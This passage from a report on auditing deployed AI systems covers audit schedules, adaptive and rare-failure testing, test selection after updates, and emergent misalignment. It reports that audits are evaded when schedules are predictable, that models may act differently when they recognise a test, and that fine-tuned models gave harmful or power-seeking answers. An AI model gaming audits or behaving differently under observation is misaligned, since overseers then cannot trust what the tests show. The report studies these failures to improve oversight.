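where p is the reported figure and n is the number of cases behind it. For a figure near 0.5, the threshold is about 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. A gap of 0.05 stands out in the larger sample but passes as noise in the smaller one. In the runs with 100 cases, even escalation to eight audits produced no finding.

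These results are all-or-nothing because the simulation leaves random error out of the misleading reports. With ordinary sampling error, a single audit of 1,000 cases would detect the gap about 89% of the time, and an audit of 100 cases about 17%. An auditor could pool ten 100-case audits to match the larger sample, but only if the system had stayed the same throughout.

Burnat and Davidson also try requiring at least 500 cases and treat any smaller report as a finding in itself. This rule catches the problem at the first periodic audit. It would also flag an honest report about a small group, such as the few customers who tell the retailer's assistant about an injury. The auditor would have to exempt such groups or collect their cases over a longer period.

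### Keeping the random draw private

Burnat and Davidson find that a company that knows the audit schedule in advance can evade detection entirely, while a private random draw restored detection in every run. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field experiment with market inspections, also supports unpredictable schedules. The auditor can still publish how many obligations each round will include and how the draw works, as long as the result of the draw stays secret until testing starts.

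For the retailer's auditor, this is a reason to accept some of the extra delay that random draws cause compared with a fixed rotation.

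## Experiments on finding and forecasting rare failures with few tests

After the retailer's auditor has drawn an obligation, it must still choose which conversations to test. Plain random sampling needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding a breach that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. Researchers have looked for ways to test fewer. An auditor can pick each case after seeing the earlier results, extrapolate from the riskiest test questions to a much larger number of questions, or make the model breach more often and then correct for the change.

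### Choosing each case after seeing the last result

People who build AI systems often test them on only 10 to 50 cases, and pick new cases according to what has already failed, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the auditor decides beforehand which cases to run and how many. If the auditor instead checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as they look bad, the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%, and if the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

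Zhou and colleagues use anytime-valid tests instead, which stay valid whenever the auditor stops and however it picks the next case. They treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the retailer's assistant must handle at least 85% of conversations properly in every sizeable group, and the auditor suspects that it handles only half of those about injuries properly. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each improper reply multiplies the stake by 0.50/0.15, or 3.33, and each proper reply multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. If the assistant only just meets the standard, the average multiplier is

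0.15 × 3.33 + 0.85 × 0.59 = 1,

so the auditor cannot expect to gain, whichever group it bets on and whenever it stops. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to one in 20, or 5%. An auditor whose stake reaches 20 can stop and report a failure. Five improper replies in ten conversations would be enough, because they take the stake to about 29.

The auditor could resume in July with the stake left over from January, which helps when earlier results influence how many audits follow. However, a long run of proper replies in January would have shrunk the stake, so a breach that began in June would take longer to show. The paper's most effective method limits this loss by dividing the stake among many possible starting points. Zhou and colleagues designed it for auditors who need time to learn where to look, but it should also help when a failure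 begins partway through.

The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated AI system with a weakness in chemistry. The system answered biology and physics questions correctly at least 85% of the time. Its accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the most severe version and 60% to 77% in the mildest. An automated auditor could check up to 250 answers. After each one, it retrained a small neural network to predict which questions the system would get wrong, and usually chose its next question from among those. The auditor was not given each question's subject.

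Across 100 simulated audits of each version, this adaptive auditor detected the weakness much more often than two auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. One sampled evenly across the known groups of questions, a form of stratified sampling. The other used 30 extra cases to choose where to sample and then kept to that plan. Both fixed-plan auditors used only the simplest betting rule, so part of the best adaptive method's lead could come from a better betting rule.

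Zhou and colleagues report that their procedures reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. In the simulation, the auditor that detected the weakness within 15 to 25 observations already knew where it was. An auditor looking for an unsuspected weakness would probably need more.

The second experiment used a real system that reads clinical notes and records facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or drug use. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. With the standard set at 83%, the adaptive auditor shifted its sampling towards the weak categories without being given the categories in advance. Among auditors not given the categories, the one using the best betting method needed the fewest cases.

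### What a pass means in an adaptive audit

Passing requires a separate test. It starts from the assumption that the auditor's way of choosing cases will lead to a weak group within a set number of cases. The system passes if the groups chosen after that point still meet the standard. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system any earlier, because the auditor might have been about to find the weakness.

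Whether a system passes therefore depends on how well the auditor searches for weaknesses. In the chemistry simulation, the two fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were mathematically correct, since each system had survived that particular audit, but readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness. When the simulated system had no weakness, the better auditors needed more cases to pass it because they kept looking for difficult questions.

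The same misreading is likely when an auditor reuses an earlier pass instead of re-testing. If a January report records only "passed", nobody in July can tell whether the auditor searched hard for weak groups or ran a fixed list of easy questions. The report should record how the auditor chose its cases and how many it ran.

These experiments also concern failures that are much more common than exposed orders. Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least 5% of cases and falls below the standard. In the earlier example, conversations on shared accounts exposed an order 5% of the time but made up only 1% of traffic, so they would not count. The auditor could include them by lowering the minimum group size to 1% and setting the standard at 99.9%. If it already suspected shared accounts, a single exposed order in the first 19 conversations would raise the stake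 above 20. But an adaptive auditor with no such suspicion learns from the failures it sees, and in ordinary traffic the first one would take about 2,000 conversations on average to appear.

### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

An auditor can learn more from a question by measuring how likely it is to produce a breach than by checking whether a single reply is acceptable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure it for every question in a small test set and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

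The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. The theory allows three shapes for the upper end of the scores. They assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of questions above a score falls in a straight line as the score increases. If one question in n scores above s, then

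ln(1/n) = a·s + b, so s = −(ln n + b)/a.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set, then put in a larger n.

Suppose the retailer's auditor measures the breach probabilities of 1,000 questions drawn from ordinary traffic. One in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points instead of ten. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, which give a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For 100,000 questions, ln n is 11.5, so the score is −1.36, which corresponds to a breach probability of about 2%.

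| Number of questions | Breach probability of the worst question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

The retailer gets 100,000 conversations in ten days. The riskiest one has only a 2% chance of causing a breach, but many others have smaller chances that add up. On the same line, the riskiest 1,000 conversations together have about a 40% chance of producing at least one breach. Asking each of the 1,000 test questions once would probably have produced none.

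### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they generated 100,000 questions and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest likelihood among 10,000 to 90,000 questions, by fitting a line to the highest scores in each sample. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

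| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Breach probability of the worst question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a set breach probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one breach overall (from 1,000 questions) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but individual errors varied widely. Of the forecasts for the worst question, 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. With larger samples of 1,000 questions, the average error fell to a factor of about 20.

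The direction of an error matters too, because underestimating a risk gives false reassurance. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk from the worst question 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The method was more accurate in a second experiment about harmful choices. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions where one answer involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error for the worst instructions was 0.06 powers of ten, or about 15%. This experiment is closer to the retailer's situation, because nobody was trying to provoke the model. But many of the probabilities were not small, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

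The forecasts rest on ten questions, so a different test set can give a very different line. If most breaches come from a rare kind of conversation that is missing from the test set, the line will not reflect them. Jones and colleagues also assume that later questions resemble the test questions, so the forecast does not cover users who adapt their questions to get round refusals. They checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, but an annual audit of the retailer would need to forecast from 1,000 conversations to a year's traffic of 3.65 million, which is 3,650 times as many.

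### Making the rare reply more common

A forecast needs accurate probabilities for individual questions, and those can also be too small to measure by repeated sampling. Importance sampling needs fewer samples. The auditor samples from an altered version of the model that breaches more often, then weights each breach by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are breaches, and each was 1,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original. The estimated breach probability for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have had about a 5% chance of including even one breach.

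Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early comparison of such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used very small models and asked how often random text would make the model output a particular next word or word fragment. They used more than four billion samples to establish the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

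Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, which meant altering the input text to make the rare event more likely and then reweighting the results. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, so they never had to produce the event. Both kinds did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event, and auditors face this problem with many latent failures.

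Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed how much testing a single reply can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, once for the model's most likely reply and then 10,000 times with random variation.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
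|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from false alarms by the automated grader. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Measuring rare failures therefore requires a grader with very few false alarms, or a person to check each reply the grader flags.

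To estimate the rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. They blended the steered model with the original to keep the two similar, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the rate of harmful replies by several orders of magnitude. An accurate rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when customers phrase the same request differently.

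### Where these methods stop working

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tests whether a method can, with little compute, produce examples of a rare behaviour that the original model would itself produce. Xun and colleagues generated a billion short replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, so that they knew the true rates and had real examples for comparison. The 21 tasks use behaviours that a program can recognise, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, which occur at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

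No method was both realistic and light on compute. Writing instructions that provoke the behaviour, or steering the model, needed little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on real examples of the behaviour, caught up only after about a million runs, because plain sampling had to find those examples first. Five more elaborate training methods from earlier work did not clearly outperform this simple fine-tuning.

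Xun and colleagues also used the altered models to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Estimates from the best provoking instructions were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning with its largest budget reduced the error to a factor of about four. An auditor who wanted only the rate would do better to count real examples. At a budget of about a million runs, the plain replies collected for fine-tuning already contained 304 of them on the median task, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%.

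The methods that need few tests are more useful for learning what a breach might look like. With 20,000 replies, plain sampling has only an 18% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, while a good provoking instruction can produce many examples in the same number of replies. But these examples may be unrepresentative. One steered model, for instance, produced swear words in the middle of gibberish. Estimates of the rate were usually too low when the altered model differed greatly from the original, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a breach is too rare to matter.

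The difference from Angell and colleagues' results probably depends partly on the behaviour. In PosteriorBench, steering produced the behaviour often enough on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine. It always worked for swearing and never for goblins, regardless of how rare each behaviour was. An auditor who has seen steering work for harmful requests therefore can't assume it will work for exposed orders.

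Longer replies and subtler behaviours made the results worse. Xun and colleagues tested two behaviours that need an AI grader, one of which was encouraging the user to commit suicide. This occurred in about 2 in 10,000 replies to the question they tested, but even a direct instruction to do it produced it in fewer than the 10% of replies they required. The methods that use few tests also produced unrealistic examples on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

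Some newer methods reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four steps of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) both divide the problem this way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses the model's internal state to guide sampling towards the rare event. For one prompt with a true rate of 9 in 100,000, its average estimates were off by 11% to 45%, depending on the settings.

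Dividing the event into steps requires a score for how close each reply came to a breach. A grader could score rudeness from mild to severe, but Xun and colleagues argue that most unwanted behaviours have no natural middle stage. For example, the retailer's assistant either shows a customer someone else's order or does not, and if it does not, its reply gives little idea of how close it came to doing so.

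### What an outside auditor may lack

Most of these experiments used access or automatic grading that the retailer's auditor may not have.

| Method | Access to the model | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice of cases | Replies only | Tens to hundreds of cases, which people can grade |
| Forecasting from the riskiest questions | Output probabilities, or a hundred or more replies to each question | An automatic check on every reply, unless output probabilities are enough |
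| Steering and reweighting | Internal activations and output probabilities | An automatic grader with few false alarms |
| Fine-tuning on real examples | Permission to train the model, and output probabilities | An automatic check on up to millions of replies |

Output probabilities are the numbers a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. An auditor can use them to calculate how likely a specific reply is without waiting for it to appear. A supplier that sells access only to finished replies does not provide them. The supplier could run these methods itself, but the auditor would then need a way to check the results.

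Without output probabilities, the auditor has to repeat each question many times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They collected at least 100 replies to each question and used a program to search them for a telling keyword. At 100 replies each, 1,000 questions would produce 100,000 replies, and a person spending five minutes on each reply would need more than 8,000 hours to grade them. A keyword check avoids that work, but only for obligations that a program can grade. Repeating questions is harder still when the assistant can issue refunds, because the auditor has to restore the test database after every attempt.

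All of these methods also assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

Adaptive choice is the easiest of these methods for an outside auditor to adopt, but the evidence for it comes from weak groups in which at least a tenth of cases fail. The other methods can be used for much rarer failures, but only where the auditor already knows which behaviour to measure.

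## Experiments on whether a change shows where failures will appear

Adaptive testing can find a weak group of cases only within the obligations an auditor has chosen to test. An auditor who uses a change trigger to choose them is assuming that the change shows which obligations it may have affected. Software engineers have relied on the same assumption for decades, and it often holds in ordinary software.

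### Tracing a change through ordinary code

After changing a program, engineers rerun its old tests to check that what used to work still works. This is called regression testing. Running every test can take a long time, so regression test selection picks only the tests that the change could affect. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, Rothermel and Harrold (1997) choose these tests using a dependency map, which records the parts of the program each test runs.

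One of their examples is a short program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests:

| File contents | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| −1 | Error |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

As each test runs, a tool records every step from one line of code to the next. If a programmer rewrites the line that returns the error, only the −1 test needs to run again, because the record shows that no other test reached that line. If the programmer instead changes the lines that run after the program has read the whole file, the other two tests need to run again. Any test left out would follow the same instructions as before, so its result could not change.

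Rothermel and Harrold call a selection safe if it includes every existing test that could expose a fault in the changed program. They prove that their method is safe if every test still describes correct behaviour and the old program passed every test. The proof also requires everything except the code, including the computer and its settings, to stay the same. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) calls this requirement the controlled-regression-testing assumption.

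A safe selection can still miss a fault because it includes only existing tests. Finding where a changed program needs new tests is a separate problem.

The method also saves little when the parts of a program are closely connected. Rosenblum and Weyuker applied a selection tool to 31 versions of the KornShell, a program that runs typed commands. The tool selected every test for 80% of the versions. The suite had only 16 tests, and many of them used all of the program's components.

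### Learning from past test results

At a large company, even the tests that a code change could affect may be too many to run. Facebook had this problem in 2018 because its developers constantly changed code in one shared repository. *Predictive test selection* describes the company's solution, a machine-learning model trained on a large record of earlier code changes and test results to choose a small subset of tests for each new change.

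In production, the system halved the infrastructure cost of testing changes while still reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is probably higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and running any one of them is enough to reveal it. If each failing test had an independent 95% chance of selection, a change that broke two tests would go undetected one time in 400.

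If an audit's change trigger worked as well, its trigger coverage would be about 95%, well above the 80% break-even in the retailer example. But Facebook still tested every change exhaustively before it reached production, a safeguard that partial re-testing usually lacks. The selected tests gave developers an early warning, and the exhaustive tests could catch what the selection had missed.

The retailer's auditor would also have far less data, and a record of a few breaches a year cannot train a model of this kind. The auditor could instead re-test whatever has failed most often, a simpler rule that *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) describes as effective even on its own. However, that rule cannot identify tests that fail for the first time, and neither can a breach trigger.

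### Why a language model has no such map

All 100 of the retailer's obligations depend on the same weights, so a safe selection after a change to the weights would include every obligation, much as the tool selected every test for most versions of the KornShell. A safe selection would also include every obligation after an edit to the standing instructions, because the model reads them in every conversation.

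The other conditions for safety also fail. When the retailer rewrites its returns policy, some of January's tests have the wrong expected refund, so the auditor has to correct them before reusing them. Replies vary from run to run, so passing a test once in January does not establish that the old version was correct. An unannounced supplier update would also break the assumption that nothing else has changed.

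An auditor may not need a safe selection, though. Facebook's selection wasn't safe, and it still caught nearly everything. A change trigger could work for a language model if changes mostly affected behaviour close to their subject, so that an edit about refunds mostly affected how the model handles refunds. Fine-tuning experiments have tested this for changes to the weights.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

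In 2023, Qi and colleagues were among the first to show that fine-tuning a model to make it better at a particular task can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) summarises research showing that a small amount of training data can be enough, even if the data is harmless, and that the effect also appears when developers train only a small set of added weights. A retailer that fine-tuned its assistant on polite, accurate refund conversations could therefore weaken its refusal of an unrelated harmful request.

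Emergent misalignment is a broader side effect, in which training on one narrow task causes harmful behaviour on many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning several models on programming answers that contained security flaws, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

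The effect did not appear in two controls, one with secure code in the training answers and one with insecure code that the data presented as educational. An auditor who knew only that the developer had trained the model on insecure code could not have told whether to expect harm elsewhere.

Later experiments show how large the effect can be. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned replies from 0% to 40.7% and lowered a separate honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), graders judged 27.7% of 2,100 replies misaligned after fine-tuning, with a 95% interval of 21% to 35%.

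Breaches this common are easy to find if the auditor tests the right behaviour. Ten conversations have a 96% chance of including at least one breach at a rate of 27.7%, and a 99.5% chance at 40.7%. But an auditor who knew that the developer had trained the model on financial advice, and re-tested only the obligations on that subject, might never test the behaviour where the breaches occur.

### How far the fine-tuning results carry over

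Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists experiments with several types of model and other training data, including bad medical advice and examples of models cheating to earn a reward. Harmless data can also have odd effects. In one experiment, training on outdated bird names unexpectedly shifted the identity a model seemed to adopt.

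The sizes of these effects are less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same replies are scored by a different grader or with a different threshold. The usual measure also does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, which may itself lead a model to give harmful answers.

These experiments also differ from ordinary product updates. Minder and colleagues, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, argue that training only on narrow data does not realistically represent a full training process, and they recommend mixing in harmless data. A supplier is unlikely to train its model only on dangerous financial advice, so weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning are probably a more realistic concern for the retailer. The experiments show that the subject of the training data can be a poor guide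 to which obligations need re-testing, but they do not show how often an ordinary update has such effects.

The model's internal activations may be a better guide to where failures will appear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the misaligned behaviour to a small set of directions in these activations. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to an untouched model made it broadly misaligned. Behaviours that look unrelated can therefore depend on a shared internal component, so a failure in one is a good reason to test the others.

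Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after fine-tuning also varied between test questions, and that a model's internal activations before the fine-tuning could partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. An auditor with access to the activations might eventually use them as a rough guide to which questions to re-test. Like Facebook's selection model, this guide would be statistical, so it could not guarantee that the selection was safe.

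Repairs can also have uneven effects. In the Llama experiment, the experimenters tried two ways of steering the damaged model back towards honesty. These raised its honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, both higher than before the fine-tuning, but 24.2% and 20.8% of replies, respectively, were still misaligned. An auditor who had found the breach through the honesty score and re-tested only that score would have recorded a successful repair.

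### When a better model fails on old cases

A new version of a model can do better on average and still fail on cases that the old version handled correctly. Researchers call these cases negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from an update of the Qwen model. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old version correctly chose the blue whale, but the new one chose the howler monkey.

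Suppose the retailer's supplier releases a new model, and the auditor tests 20 obligations with 50 conversations each. The old model passes 900 of the 1,000 conversations. The new one corrects 70 of the 100 failures but fails in 30 conversations that the old one passed, so the pass rate rises from 90% to 94%, or 940 conversations.

If 25 of the 30 new failures concern the ban on promising refunds that the returns policy rules out, the results could look like this:

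| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on improper refund promises | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| The other 19 obligations | 850 of 950 | 915 of 950 |
| Total | 900 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 |

The supplier could truthfully announce an improvement while the assistant breached this obligation in half of the relevant conversations. An auditor can detect this only by comparing results for each obligation, which requires retesting compliance with the ban.

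Negative flips, in which a new model fails a problem the old one solved, are common in practice. Sheng and Lu examined five ordinary updates within families of openly available models, plus a sixth in which the new model was much stronger than the old one. In the five ordinary updates, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems from a small set of programming tasks. The new versions failed 10 to 17 of those problems, or at least 8% in every update. On a larger set of programming tasks, the old models had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of them, or at least 5.7% in every update.

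These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used a separate reasoning phase, so the rates may differ for the best current models. The tests measured whether the models answered questions and solved programming problems correctly, not whether they complied with obligations.

One explanation for negative flips is that the old model scored the correct answer only slightly above a wrong one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) shows how a slight shift can then change an image classifier's answer. If that were the whole explanation, an auditor could choose to re-test the cases where the old model was least confident.

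Sheng and Lu tested this by calculating how often a signal ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case that stayed correct. A useless signal would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The old model's lack of confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on one set of multiple-choice questions, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the smaller set of programming tasks. This signal was therefore of little use when the model had to write a long answer, as the retailer's assistant does.

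The new model's confidence predicted flips on multiple-choice questions better, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 when the old answer was already known to be correct. Without that knowledge, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. An auditor with graded results from January knows which old answers were correct, but must run the new model on every old case to measure its confidence. This can save human graders time, but it doesn't reduce the number of conversations the auditor has to run.

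Sheng and Lu also looked at how many flips they could catch by selecting the riskiest 10% of cases. A random selection would catch about 10%. They give results for three combinations of update and task:

| Update and task | Flips caught using the new model's confidence | Flips caught by comparing the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, programming | 15.4% | 30.8% |
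| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming | 0.0% | 29.4% |

The better signal caught three or four times as many flips as chance in each case, but still missed at least 60%. Which signal was better depended on both the task and the update, so nobody could have known beforehand which to use. Most of these signals also require internal data that the retailer's auditor may not have.

### Selecting tests for prompts, models and agents

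Some AI coding agents already select their own regression tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one called Agentless, which records which tests pass before it edits the code, uses a language model to select those related to the edit, and rejects the edit if any selected test then fails. The survey calls this selection unsound, since the model may include irrelevant tests or omit relevant ones. The retailer's auditor relied on a similar judgement in July, when it picked 12 obligations that seemed related to the returns policy.

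*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a more systematic method works. The researchers divided 500 real software problems into groups of 5 to 19 that a simple coding agent had approached in similar ways. They then changed either the agent's model or its prompt, the written instructions that guide it. For each change, a program trained on the study's other changes predicted which groups of problems the agent now did worse on.

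| Change | Problems solved before and after | Groups that got worse | Share of those groups that the program identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 66% |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 80% |
| Prompt: new rules for submitting work | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 88% |
| Prompt: new format for commands | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 75% |

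After three of the four changes, the agent improved overall while some groups got worse. The change to the submission rules mainly renamed a command and clarified when to use it, yet more than half of the groups got worse. A careful engineer might have expected wide effects, since every task ends with a submission, but the edit contained nothing about the kinds of software problem that the agent then failed to solve.

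The number of groups that got worse partly reflects how Muse and colleagues counted and built them. They counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, so one extra failure could be enough. They also built the groups so that the old version had solved nearly all or failed nearly all of the problems in each, and a group with no failures could only stay the same or get worse.

The last column is the closest to a measurement of trigger coverage for a system built on a language model. Its values range from 66% to 88%, so some fall below the retailer's 80% break-even and some above it. The system is too different from Facebook's for a direct comparison, but the results give no reason to assume that an AI audit could match Facebook's 95%.

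The program also raised false alarms. Its error rates seem to come from test sets in which Muse and colleagues had arranged for half of the groups to be worse. In the real Claude update, only 7 of the 52 groups got worse. With the same error rates, the program would have selected about 18 groups, of which about five had got worse.

The selection itself required test runs, because the program could not make a prediction from the change alone. It first needed the changed agent's results on one to four problems in each of the 52 groups. At four problems per group, that is 208 problems, or 42% of the whole test set.

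With only one problem from each group, the method needed about a tenth of the tests but worked less well. Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by how early it placed the groups that had got worse. For the switch to Kimi, the score was 8% better than for a random order with one problem per group, and 37% better with four. For the Claude update, the improvement rose from 14% to 46%. Groups that had got worse were also harder for the program to identify after changes that altered the agent's behaviour less, so updates that change behaviour only slightly may be the hardest to audit selectively.

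The method therefore starts with a very light test of everything, followed by a second round of selective tests. An auditor could do the same by running a few conversations on every obligation, then adding more where the results look worse than before. This differs from deciding in advance that 80 obligations need no tests.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running the same compact set of tests after every change, rather than selecting tests each time. This would apply to any change to the model, the prompts or the document retrieval method, and to major updates to the documents themselves. The set would cover the system's main uses and earlier failures. A fixed set removes the risk of tracing a change to the wrong obligations, but it can keep missing the same breach. Adding a few randomly chosen tests would reduce that risk.

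### Trigger coverage for each kind of change

The retailer's model runs alongside ordinary code, such as the program that pays refunds. If a programmer changes how that program rounds a payment, a dependency map can show which of its tests to repeat, and coverage can be very high. The map is less useful if the code supplies text to the model, because a change in how the program presents a customer's order could affect whatever the model outputs next, in ways the map does not show.

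Tool changes are harder to assess, because Muse and colleagues tested only prompt and model changes, and nobody seems to have measured trigger coverage for tools. Suppose the retailer changes the program that the assistant uses to look up deliveries. The auditor can search the logs and repeat the January test conversations that used it. This is a reasonable start, but it can miss conversations that the change affects. An ordinary program follows the same path until it reaches the changed code, whereas the assistant may use a tool in July that it did not use in the same conversation in January. If a certain type of conversation calls the tool 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of January's 50 conversations of that type called it. If the retailer also changes the description that the model uses to decide when to call the tool, every conversation may be affected.

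The 75% and 88% for prompt changes in the coding experiment came from a method that had already tried some problems from every group. The retailer's auditor had only the subject of the June edit to work from. No one has measured coverage under that method, but it is probably lower because the auditor has less information. The 70% trigger coverage assumed in the retailer example could therefore be too high for prompt edits.

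A change to the weights gives the auditor the least guidance, so the safest response is to test every obligation at least briefly. Ten conversations on each of 100 obligations would use 1,000 of the auditor's 5,000 conversations, and would have a 96% chance of revealing any given breach that occurs at the 27.7% rate found after fine-tuning. The auditor could spend the other 4,000 on the obligations that looked worse and on those where a breach would do most harm. Ten conversations have less than a 10% chance of revealing a breach that occurs in one conversation in 100, so a clean result would be weak grounds for carrying an earlier pass forward.

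## What repeated audits of deployed models have found

The experimenters who studied fine-tuning and updates either made the changes themselves or compared versions with different names. The retailer's auditor may not know whether the supplier has changed anything. The most direct way to learn whether an old result still describes the system is to repeat the audit.

### One audit, three times in 13 months

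Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich did this with a simulated investment decision in *Auditing a Moving Target*. Each model received a prompt to act as a venture capitalist and a short pitch for a start-up that made a language-learning tool. The model replied with a decision and, if it invested, an amount in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini used six universities and 36 names from six origin groups. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, and each had a less prestigious counterpart in the same country. With 25 repetitions of every combination, one run of a model on one pitch took 5,400 calls.

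The first round, in September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Facchini repeated the audit in September 2026 and again five weeks later, adding newer models and one from a fifth provider, Anthropic. The three rounds took 248,400 calls, most of them in October 2026, when Facchini also varied the pitch.

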